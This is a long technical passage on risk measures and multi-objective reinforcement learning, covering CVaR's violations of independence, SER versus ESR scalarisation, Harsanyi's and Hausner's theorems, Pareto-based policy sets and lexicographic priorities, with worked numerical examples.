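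Although CVaR breaks independence, it cannot produce the Allais pattern. Yaari's agent prefers the certain million to option B only if $1 - w(0.99) > 4w(0.10)$, and prefers D to C only if $4w(0.10) > w(0.11) - w(0.10)$. If $\alpha$ is at most 0.9, then $w(0.10) = 0$, so D is worthless and the agent cannot prefer it to C. If $\alpha$ is larger, $w$ rises by the same amount, $0.01/\alpha$, from 0.10 to 0.11 as from 0.99 to 1, so the two conditions contradict each other. Evidence that people make the Allais choices therefore does not directly support CVaR as a description of their preferences.

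### The reversals

Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which CVaR breaks independence. The agent chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2, and CVaR values each option by its average over the worst half of cases. The certain 0 is worth 0 and the gamble is worth −1, because its worst half consists entirely of the −1. The agent therefore takes the certain 0.

If each option is mixed evenly with a certain 2, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 2. Its worst half is all zeros, so it is still worth 0. The second becomes a 1/4 chance of −1 and a 3/4 chance of 2. Its worst half is now split evenly between −1 and 2, so it is worth 0.5. The agent switches to the gamble, although independence requires the same choice in both cases. It switches because the certain 2, though common to both options, changes which other outcomes count as the worst half.

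CVaR keeps the same ranking when payoffs are mixed instead of probabilities, as Yaari's axiom requires. Averaging each payoff with 2 turns the certain 0 into a certain 1, and the gamble into an even chance of 0.5 or 2. Their CVaRs are 1 and 0.5, so the certain payoff still ranks higher. But a random event that sends the agent down one of two paths mixes probabilities.

Mixing reverses the ranking of the same lotteries under VaR at the 30 per cent level, with values of 0 and −1 before mixing and 0 and 2 after. Their ranking under EVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ stays the same, but it reverses if every outcome of 2 is changed to 5, with values of 0 and −1 before mixing and 0 and 0.14 after.

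For mean minus twice the variance, take the certain 0 and the even chance of 0 or 2, which score 0 and −1. Mixed evenly with a certain 2, the certain 0 becomes an even chance of 0 or 2 and scores −1. The gamble becomes a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and scores 0. The order flips because the variance of an even mixture of $A$ and $C$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C) + \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[C]\bigr)^2.$$

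The last term penalises options whose mean is far from that of $C$. It adds 1 to the variance of the first mixture but only 0.25 to that of the second.

Some risk measures satisfy part of the independence axiom. Föllmer and Weber discuss one half of betweenness, the requirement that if two lotteries have the same value, a random choice between them must also have that value. CVaR does not meet this requirement. If CVaR is the average over the worst half of cases, a certain 0.5 and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of −1 and a 3/4 chance of 2 both have a CVaR of 0.5, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of only 0.125.

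Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, expectiles are the only family that passes. An expectile is the number at which the average gain above it equals the average shortfall below it multiplied by a fixed factor of at least 1. Expectiles still break full independence. With a factor of 2.5, the two options in the CVaR example score 0 and −0.14 before mixing with the certain 2, and 0.57 and 0.64 after, so mixing reverses their ranking.

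### The best policy and the whole ranking

Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in a two-step problem. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best action is the one that gives whichever reward the agent did not receive first.

Suppose the first reward is a fair coin flip and $c = 3$. Always taking the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores $1.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 for certain, which scores 1. This second policy scores higher whenever $c > 2$. If the state does not record the first reward, a policy that depends only on the state cannot choose the opposite, and no Markov reward can make choosing the opposite better than every other policy.

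Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of their temporal axiom and say that a larger state overcomes the problem. The objective does violate that axiom, but the example also violates independence. After a first reward of 1, the agent chooses between a total of 2 and a total of 1. When certain, these totals score 2 and 1. Mixing each evenly with a certain total of 1, which the agent gets if the coin lands the other way, changes the scores to 0.75 and 1 and reverses the preference.

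A larger state does recover the best policy. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(X) = \max_z\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[X - c(X - z)^2\bigr].$$

For each fixed target $z$, the expression on the right is an expected utility. In the two-step problem the best target is 1. With that target, totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1. If the state records the first reward, the designer can use the change in this utility as the agent's reward at each step, and the agent will choose the opposite.

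This reward does not represent the original preferences, since it ranks a certain 2 below a certain 1. If the environment changes so that the first reward is 1 with probability above two thirds, the variance-penalised objective favours always taking the second reward of 1, but an agent with the reward designed for the fair coin still turns it down after a first reward of 1. The designer would then have to work out a new target and a new reward.

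The same distinction applies to CVaR, which Hau and colleagues also write as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z - X, 0)\bigr] \right\}.$$

With $z$ fixed, maximising this means minimising the average shortfall below $z$, which is an expected-utility problem. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt a theorem of Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott to show that, with the right target, a policy that solves this problem is also optimal for CVaR.

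CVaR reverses in the earlier example because the best target $z$ is 0 in the first choice and 2 in the second. With $z = 0$, the certain 0 and the gamble score 0 and −1 before mixing, and 0 and −0.5 after. With $z = 2$, they score −2 and −1 before mixing, and 0 and 0.5 after. The ranking stays the same when either target is fixed. A larger state therefore recovers a policy that is optimal for CVaR, but it does not recover CVaR's ranking of all lotteries, just as it does not for any other goal that violates independence.

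### Why designers use these measures anyway

CVaR is attractive partly because it is easy to specify. A designer can ask for good results in the worst 5 per cent of episodes without drawing a utility curve, and CVaR is measured in the same units as the reward. The level $\alpha$ has no units, so it stays the same if the designer switches from pounds to pence, whereas the variance penalty $c$ and the exponential parameter $k$ must both be divided by 100 to keep the same preferences.

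Regulation has also made the measures familiar. Föllmer and Weber called VaR the industry standard in 2015 and noted that CVaR has a prominent role in the Swiss Solvency Test, which sets capital requirements for insurers. Hau and colleagues cite the Basel Committee's 2019 banking rules as adopting such measures. A regulator mainly wants to know how much capital would make a position acceptable, which translation invariance makes easy to calculate. If a position is acceptable when its CVaR is at least zero, one with a CVaR of −10 million needs 10 million more in capital. Violating independence may do little harm for this purpose. It matters more for an agent that must choose actions in many branches of an uncertain future, because each branch is part of a larger mixture.

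Risk measures are used in reinforcement learning mainly to avoid disasters. *ACReL* (2021) explains that an agent trained on CVaR accepts a lower average return if this lets it avoid catastrophic trajectories. Hau and colleagues list applications of risk-averse methods in autonomous driving, collision avoidance for robots, the timing of liver transplants and HIV treatment. But CVaR depends only on the tail, so at the 10 per cent level the robot's search has a CVaR of −2 whether success brings two cans or two thousand.

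As *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, CVaR also protects against errors in the agent's model, because it equals the average return under the worst permitted change to the probabilities. An owner who thinks the battery might die twice as often as estimated can set $\alpha = 0.5$ and know that searching still averages at least 0.48. The guarantee covers only permitted changes and excludes outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. Föllmer and Weber report that the Turner Review of the 2008 financial crisis criticised banks for relying too much on a single model fitted to past data. Regulators responded with a "stressed" VaR that also uses data from periods of severe losses.

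These measures are also difficult to estimate from data. CVaR is meant to respond to extreme results, so a few of them can change it a great deal, though they barely move VaR. At the 1 per cent level, a thousand episodes give only ten results from the tail, and one unusually large loss among them can dominate the CVaR estimate.

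## Several objectives: combining before or after averaging

Risk measures such as CVaR rank distributions of a single return, but many tasks have several. A self-driving car should be safe, quick and comfortable, and a taxi firm may want to serve two neighbourhoods equally well. The usual model for such tasks is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the ordinary process but gives a vector of rewards at each step, with one entry per objective. With $d$ objectives, the return is also a vector,

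$$G = (G_1, \dots, G_d),$$

where $G_i$ is the discounted sum of the rewards for objective $i$.

One vector may be better on safety and another on speed, so the agent needs a rule for comparing them. Most designers choose a function $u$ that turns a vector into one number, a step called scalarisation. They must also decide whether to apply $u$ before or after averaging.

### Averages first or outcomes first

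Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two options. Scalarised expected returns (SER) average each objective first and then combine the averages:

$$u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G]\bigr).$$

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) combine the objectives within each outcome and then average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(G)\bigr].$$

Researchers in this field call $u$ a utility function in both cases, but only ESR is an expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

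If $u$ is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other functions, the order can matter. Let $u$ be the smaller of two objectives, and suppose the agent can get either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Each outcome on its own scores 0. A fair coin flip between them gives each objective an average of 0.5, so the coin flip scores 0.5 under SER. It scores 0 under ESR, which averages the scores of the two outcomes.

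SER therefore violates independence. The agent is indifferent between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed evenly with $(0,1)$. But the first mixture is the fair coin flip, which scores 0.5, and the second is just $(0,1)$, which scores 0.

ESR satisfies independence because it assigns a number to each history and ranks lotteries by the average. With a nonlinear $u$, it usually loses additivity over time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates this with a $u$ that multiplies two objectives. An agent that has collected nothing so far prefers a future worth $(1,1)$ to one worth $(10,0)$, since the products are 1 and 0. If it has already collected $(0,10)$, the totals become $(1,11)$ and $(10,10)$, and it prefers the second future, since the products are now 11 and 100. The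 agent therefore has to know its running total for every objective, just as the square-root owner's robot has to count its cans.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. His theorem, as Skalse and Abate state it, assumes that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member gets the same expected utility from both. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

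The proof is short. By the last assumption, the group's expected utility depends only on the vector of the members' expected utilities, so we can write it as a function $W$ of that vector. Mixing two lotteries mixes the members' expected utilities and the group's in the same proportion. Hence, for any attainable vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$W(pa + (1-p)b) = p\,W(a) + (1-p)\,W(b),$$

and a function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. Some weights may be negative, unless we also require the group to favour whatever all its members favour.

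If we treat each objective as a member of the group, SER satisfies the indifference assumption because it depends only on the averages. With a nonlinear $u$, however, it generally violates independence. ESR satisfies independence but can violate the indifference assumption. For example, a coin flip between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a coin flip between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both give each objective an average of 0.5. If $u$ returns the smaller of the two values, ESR scores the first coin flip 0 and the second 0.5. Only a weighted sum satisfies both assumptions in general.

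In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that a group must obey independence. Suppose two people have an equal claim to something they cannot share. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, but tossing a coin seems better than either, because it gives both a chance. Independence rules this preference out. SER ranks the coin toss above either outcome when it scores by the smaller objective, and so does Garrabrant's geometric average of expected utilities.

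A defender of independence can reply, as with the Allais choices, that the outcomes differ because losing a fair draw is not the same as being passed over without one. This reply works if the draw is an event in the agent's history, but not if the agent only randomises internally.

### One trip or many

Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, recommends SER when a user cares about the average over many runs and ESR when each run matters by itself. A commuter who takes the same route every day wants a low average travel time over the year. A patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment and gains nothing from good results in other patients.

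The commuter can keep independence, however. If the year is what matters, an expected utility can treat the whole year as the outcome and apply $u$ to its average. If the agent that flips a coin between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ does so every day, the expected value of the smaller of the two objectives' daily averages is 0 after one day, 0.25 after two and about 0.46 after a hundred. It approaches SER's figure of 0.5 as the number of days grows.

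SER is thus an approximation to ESR over a long series of runs. But it gives the same score to an agent that flips coins and one that takes turns between the two objectives, even though taking turns is better because it reaches exactly 0.5 after every even number of days. The approximation also doesn't support Diamond's preference, since his example is a one-time allocation of a single good.

### Linear weights and a single reward

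Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. They define a multi-objective problem as a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each objective, which corresponds to SER. If a single Markov reward with the same states and discount ranks all policies in the same order as this rule, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards.

This does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem, because the version that Skalse and Abate state assumes a finite set of outcomes and covers every lottery over them, whereas an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some lotteries. They show that no Markov reward can represent a ranking of policies by their smallest expected return, unless one objective has the smallest return under every policy. Nor can one represent a ranking by the number of objectives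 that reach a set threshold, unless the choice of policy does not affect whether any threshold is met. Rankings based on strict priorities or limits also cannot be represented, apart from trivial cases.

A weighted sum can rule out the plan a designer wants. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi has three steps left and can complete $(3,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(0,2)$ rides in two neighbourhoods. With weight $w$ on the first neighbourhood and $1-w$ on the second, the balanced plan always scores 1. Serving only the first neighbourhood scores $3w$, which exceeds 1 when $w > 1/3$, and serving only the second scores $2(1-w)$, which exceeds 1 when $w < 1/2$. At least one of these conditions holds for every $w$, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan.

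If utility is the product of the two objectives, the balanced plan scores higher under ESR but lower under SER. If the taxi serves only the first neighbourhood with probability 0.4 and only the second with probability 0.6, each neighbourhood gets 1.2 rides on average. The product of these averages is 1.44, compared with 1 for the balanced plan. A designer who wants both neighbourhoods to get a taxi every day needs ESR.

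Even a weighted sum may not be a Markov reward if the objectives have different discount rates. Pitis, Bailey and Ba state this result in the title of their 2022 workshop paper, *Rational multi-objective agents must admit non-Markov reward representations*, which Bowling and colleagues cite. For example, suppose the total utility is $G_1 + G_2$, with a discount of 0.5 for the first objective and 0.9 for the second, and the agent must choose between 1 unit of the first and half a unit of the second. If the choice comes immediately, the options are worth 1 and 0.5. If it comes two steps later, they are worth 0.25 and 0.405 viewed from the start, so the best plan changes although the options are the same.

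For a step with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ followed by history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r_1 + r_2 + 0.5\,G_1(h) + 0.9\,G_2(h).$$

This is not a constant plus a multiple of $G_1(h) + G_2(h)$, so memorylessness fails, although independence still holds. Adding the elapsed time to the state solves the problem. The designer can then use a single discount of 0.5 and multiply the second objective's reward by $1.8^n$ after $n$ steps, since $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$.

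### When a best policy exists

An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has a best policy. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this can fail with several objectives, even if $u$ always increases when any objective does. Suppose the agent acts once, choosing between the rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $u(x,y) = x/2 + y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x$ is above zero. If the agent chooses $(1,0)$ with probability $p$, its SER score is $2 - p/2$ for every positive $p$, but only 1 when $p = 0$. Reducing $p$ raises the score as long as $p$ stays positive, so there is no best policy.

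The jump in $u$ causes this. If $u$ is continuous, Rodriguez-Soto proves that SER has a best policy from any given starting state, and that this policy needs no memory, though it may have to randomise. Skalse and Abate explain their result about the smallest expected return by saying that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. That explanation fits ESR, but under SER an agent choosing between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at every step can flip a fair coin each time. No Markov reward can make this policy better than both policies that always choose the same action, because with a single reward its value is the average of theirs.

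It is harder to find one policy that is best from every state. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent collects $(1,0)$ and then chooses between $(2,20)$ and $(3,1)$, with $u(x,y) = \sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$. The totals from the start are $(3,20)$ and $(4,1)$, which score 4.16 and 4.17, so $(3,1)$ is better. But the rewards after the first step alone score 3.24 and 3.21, so from there $(2,20)$ is better. Rodriguez-Soto shows that under SER, a policy that is best from every state is guaranteed to exist when $u$ is an increasing function of a weighted sum, because $u$ then ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does.

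For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto argues that a continuous $u$ again guarantees a best policy without memory, given an unproved assumption about which returns such policies can reach. This claim fails when the agent chooses between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ forever, with a discount of 0.5 and $u$ equal to the smaller objective. Choosing $(1,0)$ once and $(0,1)$ ever after gives a return of $(1,1)$ and a score of 1. An agent without memory must use the same probabilities at every step, so it cannot reliably follow that sequence. If it flips a fair coin each time, it scores 0.5 on average, and no other fixed probability reaches 1. The assumption holds here, so it is not enough to prove the claim.

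### Learning under SER

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience and then picks the best action state by state. With several objectives, the estimates become vectors, and $u$ ranks them. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested this approach under SER on a small task called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses a route for each leg:

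| Route | Chance of success | Time from A to B | Time from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 | 8 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

A failed direct flight takes 1 unit of time on the way out and 7 on the way back. The goal is to minimise the average time while completing at least 88 per cent of trips. Of the nine policies without randomisation, the best is to fly direct to B and return by the indirect route. This policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 units on average.

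Q-learning found this policy in only 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it learned the opposite order, indirect out and direct back, which has the same success rate but takes 19.9 units. Two runs ended with a policy that missed the 88 per cent target. Ding and colleagues then reduced the learning rate gradually to zero, so that chance results had less effect on the estimates. With this change, all 20 runs learned the slower policy.

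The algorithm fails because it chooses at B using only the information available there. It picks the direct flight from B, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is faster than the indirect one. But if the ship also flew direct to B, the whole trip succeeds only 81 per cent of the time. The right choice at B depends on how many ships never reach it, and the running total doesn't include this, because every ship that reaches B has the same success score so far. This violates independence, because what happens in one branch changes the best action in another.

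Ding and colleagues tried several remedies. Penalising the loss of a ship led to the best policy in all 20 runs, but in none after they added an intermediate stop to the direct route. An algorithm that also tracked average results across all episodes succeeded in all 20 runs of the original task, but in none after they changed the times so that the opposite order was best. Committing to a complete policy at the start of each episode worked in 59 of 60 runs across three versions of the task. However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching 59,049 with three actions and ten states.

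Even this last method found the best policy in only 37 of 60 runs when the learning rate was constant. A few lucky flights could raise a bad policy's estimated success rate above the hard threshold of 88 per cent, making the policy look acceptable.

Ding and colleagues consider only policies that do not randomise, because randomised policies are unacceptable in some applications. But a ship that randomises can do better. If it teleports to B with probability 0.8, takes the indirect route there otherwise, and always returns by the indirect route, it succeeds exactly 88 per cent of the time and takes 11.2 units on average, compared with 14.5 without randomising. Teleporting out every time would succeed only 85 per cent of the time, which misses the target. Mixing that policy with a slower one meets the target, much as the coin flip gave a value of 0.5 to two outcomes that each score 0.

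### Computing ESR

Under ESR, the best choice at B would not depend on ships that never arrived, because each trip has its own utility. But the agent must track the running total for every objective. Peng and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step, using a table with an entry for each combination of state, number of steps left and rounded running totals. If $u$ is uniformly continuous, rounding finely enough gives a policy within any chosen margin of the best.

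The computation grows with the square of the number of states but exponentially with the number of objectives. Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of running totals in the table when there is one objective and multiplies it by 32 when there are five.

Peng and colleagues compared the algorithm with four simpler methods for controlling a taxi that had 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers on a 15-by-15 grid. When $u$ was the geometric mean of the rewards from the queues, the algorithm scored 7.56 with two queues, against 6.41 for the best alternative. With five queues, the scores were 2.31 and 1.18. A method with equal linear weights scored 0 throughout, because the geometric mean is zero if any queue gets no service.

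The results were less clear when $u$ was the smallest of the rewards. With two queues, the algorithm scored 3.00, while a method that served each queue for a fixed period scored 4.07. The experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not rule out this result. The taxi's moves had no random effects, so these tests do not show how well the algorithm performs when they do.

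### Concave combinations for safety

A designer may want an agent to be careful about safety without neglecting its task. One approach applies a concave function to each objective and adds the results. For example, let

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & \text{if } x > 0, \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$f$ falls exponentially as losses grow, so good results on the task can rarely make up for a serious safety failure. Each further gain adds less to $f$, but the total has no upper limit, so the agent always has some reason to do the task better. If $f$ were also $1 - e^{-x}$ for gains, improving from 5 to 10 would add less than 0.01.

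Whether the designer applies $f$ before or after averaging can change the agent's decision. Suppose a plan scores 10 on the task, and its safety score is −10 with 10 per cent probability and 0 otherwise. SER averages first, giving a safety score of −1, so the plan is worth $\ln 11 + 1 - e = 0.68$. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent goes ahead. ESR applies $f$ first, so the rare failure alone contributes about −2,200, and the agent refuses. Under SER, a small certain harm and a rare disaster with the same average count as equally bad, so a designer who wants protection from disasters should use ESR.

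A smooth function can also be easier to learn with than a hard safety threshold, because progress on the task always adds something to the combined score. With a hard threshold, an agent's exploratory mistakes early in training may keep its safety score below the threshold whatever it does. Progress on the task then adds very little to the combined score, and the agent may stop working on the task.

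### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger, for example, needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recall where it hid them and social intelligence to mislead thieves. They treat reward as a single number and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions usually do not generalise.

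In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single number is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums cannot select some good compromises and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They also argue that one reward signal could not combine animals' many separate drives, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

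The two papers partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities arise when an agent pursues a reward. They distinguish this from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can express every goal. A squirrel could become clever by pursuing food even if some other goals had no suitable reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it can account for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may, for instance, want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

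Whether a single reward can express a goal with several objectives depends largely on whether the objectives are combined before or after averaging. A reward can represent any ESR goal if the state includes enough memory, and Silver and colleagues are right about risk-averse utilities. But no amount of memory lets a reward represent SER with a nonlinear $u$.

The argument from pain and hunger is weaker. An animal's hunger is part of its state, so a single reward can give food more weight as hunger grows. Objectives with different discount rates are harder to combine, but adding the elapsed time to the state makes it possible.

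Keeping objectives separate has a practical advantage even when $u$ is a weighted sum and the user's preferences satisfy independence. If the weights change, an agent that has learned about each objective can adjust almost at once, while one that has learned only from a total has no basis for adapting. In their 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues describe a network that takes the parameters of $u$ as an input and learns policies for many trade-offs together, so the user can compare the resulting behaviour before choosing a trade-off.

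## Incomplete rankings, priorities and constraints

A user who compares policies before choosing a trade-off does not yet have a function $u$ that ranks them all, but can still reject any policy that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest. This rule, called Pareto dominance, satisfies the independence axiom but leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Strict priorities also satisfy independence but violate a different axiom, while limits on averages violate two axioms.

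### Pareto dominance

Under Pareto dominance, one policy is at least as good as another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, gives an example with four settings for a traffic light:

| Setting | Average delay (minutes) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 9 | 7.5 |
| Fast | 8 | 7 |
| Slow | 12 | 7 |

The fast setting dominates the slow one, which takes longer and is no safer. No setting dominates the cautious, middle or fast one, so the Pareto ranking leaves these three unranked and violates completeness. It also does not rank them as equally good. If the cautious and fast settings were equally good, cutting a second from the cautious setting's delay would make it better than the fast one, but under Pareto dominance the two would still be unranked.

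Independence holds because mixing two policies with the same third one, in the same proportion, shrinks every difference between their averages by the same factor without changing its sign. The break-even version of continuity fails along with completeness. For example, $(0.6, 0.2)$ is better than $(0,0)$ and worse than $(1,1)$, but no mixture of those two is as good as it, because every such mixture has two equal averages. Theories of incomplete preference use a weaker condition, which Pareto dominance satisfies: if a preference holds for mixing probabilities arbitrarily close to $p$, it also holds at $p$.

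*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for incomplete preferences. It uses a single utility function whose average is higher for $A$ than for $B$ whenever the agent strictly prefers $A$ to $B$. A higher average does not necessarily mean that the agent prefers $A$. For the traffic light, any weighted sum with positive weights is such a function, but it also ranks the cautious setting against the fast one, which the original preferences do not.

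Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, reproduce the gaps as well by using a set $U$ of utility functions that must all agree:

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. For Pareto dominance, $U$ can contain one utility function per objective. Adding nonnegative weighted sums of these functions to $U$ doesn't change the ranking, because a policy that is at least as good on every objective also has at least as high a sum.

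*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that independence yields a form of expected-utility representation even without continuity, completeness or transitivity. The result holds for any preference relation that counts each lottery as at least as good as itself. The paper then adds the other three axioms one at a time to show how the representation becomes more specific.

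A majority vote among three objectives, for example, breaks only transitivity. Suppose $A$ is at least as good as $B$ if $A$'s average is at least as high as $B$'s on at least two of the three objectives, and three policies have averages $(3,2,1)$, $(1,3,2)$ and $(2,1,3)$. Then $(1,3,2)$ beats $(3,2,1)$, $(2,1,3)$ beats $(1,3,2)$, and $(3,2,1)$ beats $(2,1,3)$.

### Why algorithms return a set of policies

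When the designer does not know the user's $u$, an algorithm can learn several policies and let the user choose among them. Every policy is best for some $u$, since a constant $u$ makes all policies equally good. Algorithms therefore make assumptions about the user to narrow down which policies to learn, and different assumptions lead to different sets.

A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every choice of linear weights. For the traffic light, the cautious and fast settings are enough. A coin flip between them averages 9 minutes of delay and a safety score of 8, while the middle setting has the same delay and a safety score of 7.5. So for any positive weights, at least one of the two settings scores higher than the middle one.

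The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates. For any user who applies an increasing $u$ to the averages, it includes a best policy if one exists. If the light must keep to one setting, the front also includes the middle one. A city that allows an average delay of at most 9 minutes would choose the middle setting because it is safer than the fast one. If the light can pick a setting at random and only averages matter, the coin flip is better than the middle setting. Mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set then reach every point on the front.

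Röpke's experiments show how much a method can miss by assuming linear weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, and some points on the front are not optimal under any linear weights. Two versions of Röpke's algorithm, which searches for the front directly, found the whole front. Two methods based on linear weights left average gaps of 5.2 and 28.6 in the units of the return. In Minecart, a task whose front has no such points, the two linear methods each left a gap of 0.42, while three versions of Röpke's algorithm left gaps of 0.54 to 1.11.

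Both sets are based only on averages, so they can omit the best policy for a user who applies $u$ to each outcome. In another of Röpke's examples, a patient scores a treatment by multiplying its effectiveness by its comfort. One treatment gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with equal probability, and another always gives $(0.45, 0.45)$. The risky treatment dominates the steady one because it averages 0.5 on each objective, but its score is always 0, while the steady treatment scores about 0.20.

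In 2023, Röpke and colleagues proposed the distributional undominated set, which is defined by comparing policies' whole distributions of outcomes. For each policy, let $F(v)$ be the probability that every objective $i$ comes out at or below its threshold $v_i$. One policy dominates another if its $F$ is not higher at any $v$ and the distribution of at least one objective, taken alone, is strictly better. The set contains every policy that no other policy dominates. It includes the whole Pareto front and, in the medical example, the steady treatment. Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set, which excludes any policy that a mixture of other policies dominates. This smaller set can omit part of the Pareto front and can include policies outside it.

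Röpke's guarantee for the larger set covers users with two objectives for whom a gain in one is worth no more when the other is already high. It does not cover the patient, who multiplies the objectives and so values a gain in comfort more when the treatment is effective. The set can therefore omit the patient's best option. Suppose treatment $X$ gives $(2.1, 4)$ with probability 2/3 and $(4, 2)$ otherwise, while $Y$ gives $(2,2)$, $(2,4)$ or $(4,4)$ with equal probability. $X$ dominates $Y$, but the patient prefers $Y$ because its average product is 9.33, compared with 8.27 for $X$. Rodriguez-Soto is therefore wrong that every user with a strictly increasing $u$ prefers a policy that is dominant in this sense.

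### Strict priorities

A designer who wants safety to come before everything else can use a lexicographic ordering, which compares lotteries by their average on the top-priority objective and uses the next objective only to break ties. This ordering ranks every pair of lotteries. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in equal proportion never changes which objective is the first to differ or which lottery is better on it.

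The ordering violates continuity. With outcomes written as (safety, cans), it ranks $(1,1)$ above $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ above $(0,0)$. A mixture that gives $(1,1)$ with probability $p$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise averages $(p,p)$. This mixture is worse than $(1,0)$ for every $p$ below 1 and better at $p = 1$, so no value of $p$ makes the two equally good.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that this pattern is general. In the version of his theorem given in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome has a vector of utilities and the agent compares the average vectors lexicographically. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, one number is enough. This version allows only finitely many entries in the vector, which may not be enough when there are infinitely many histories. For example, an agent might first minimise the chance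 that an episode ends after one step, then the chance that it ends after two, and so on for every number of steps.

No weighted sum gives the same ranking. A mixture of $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ can average $(1-\varepsilon, 1)$ for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. To rank $(1,0)$ above it, the weight on safety must be more than $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight on cans, so no finite weight works for every $\varepsilon$. A weighted sum may still give the same best policy in a particular environment. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, three actions are worth $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the sum $10x + y$ is highest for $(1,1)$, the correct choice.

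Rodriguez-Soto proves that for any complete and transitive ranking of policies in a finite environment, some function of the average returns has the same best policies, provided each state has a best policy. The function used in the proof is positive for the best policies and zero for the rest, so it doesn't help find them. Rodriguez-Soto also claims this result for functions applied to each outcome before averaging, but Diamond's coin toss is a counterexample, because expected utility can't rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes.

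*Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends Hausner's theorem to sequences of steps by adding memorylessness, which lets the agent ignore the past when it compares futures. The result resembles the formula for ordinary rewards:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r(t)$ is a vector of rewards. Unless step $t$ ends the episode, $\Gamma(t)$ is a matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying by this matrix can add a multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one. This leaves the ranking unchanged because the lower entry matters only when the higher ones tie.

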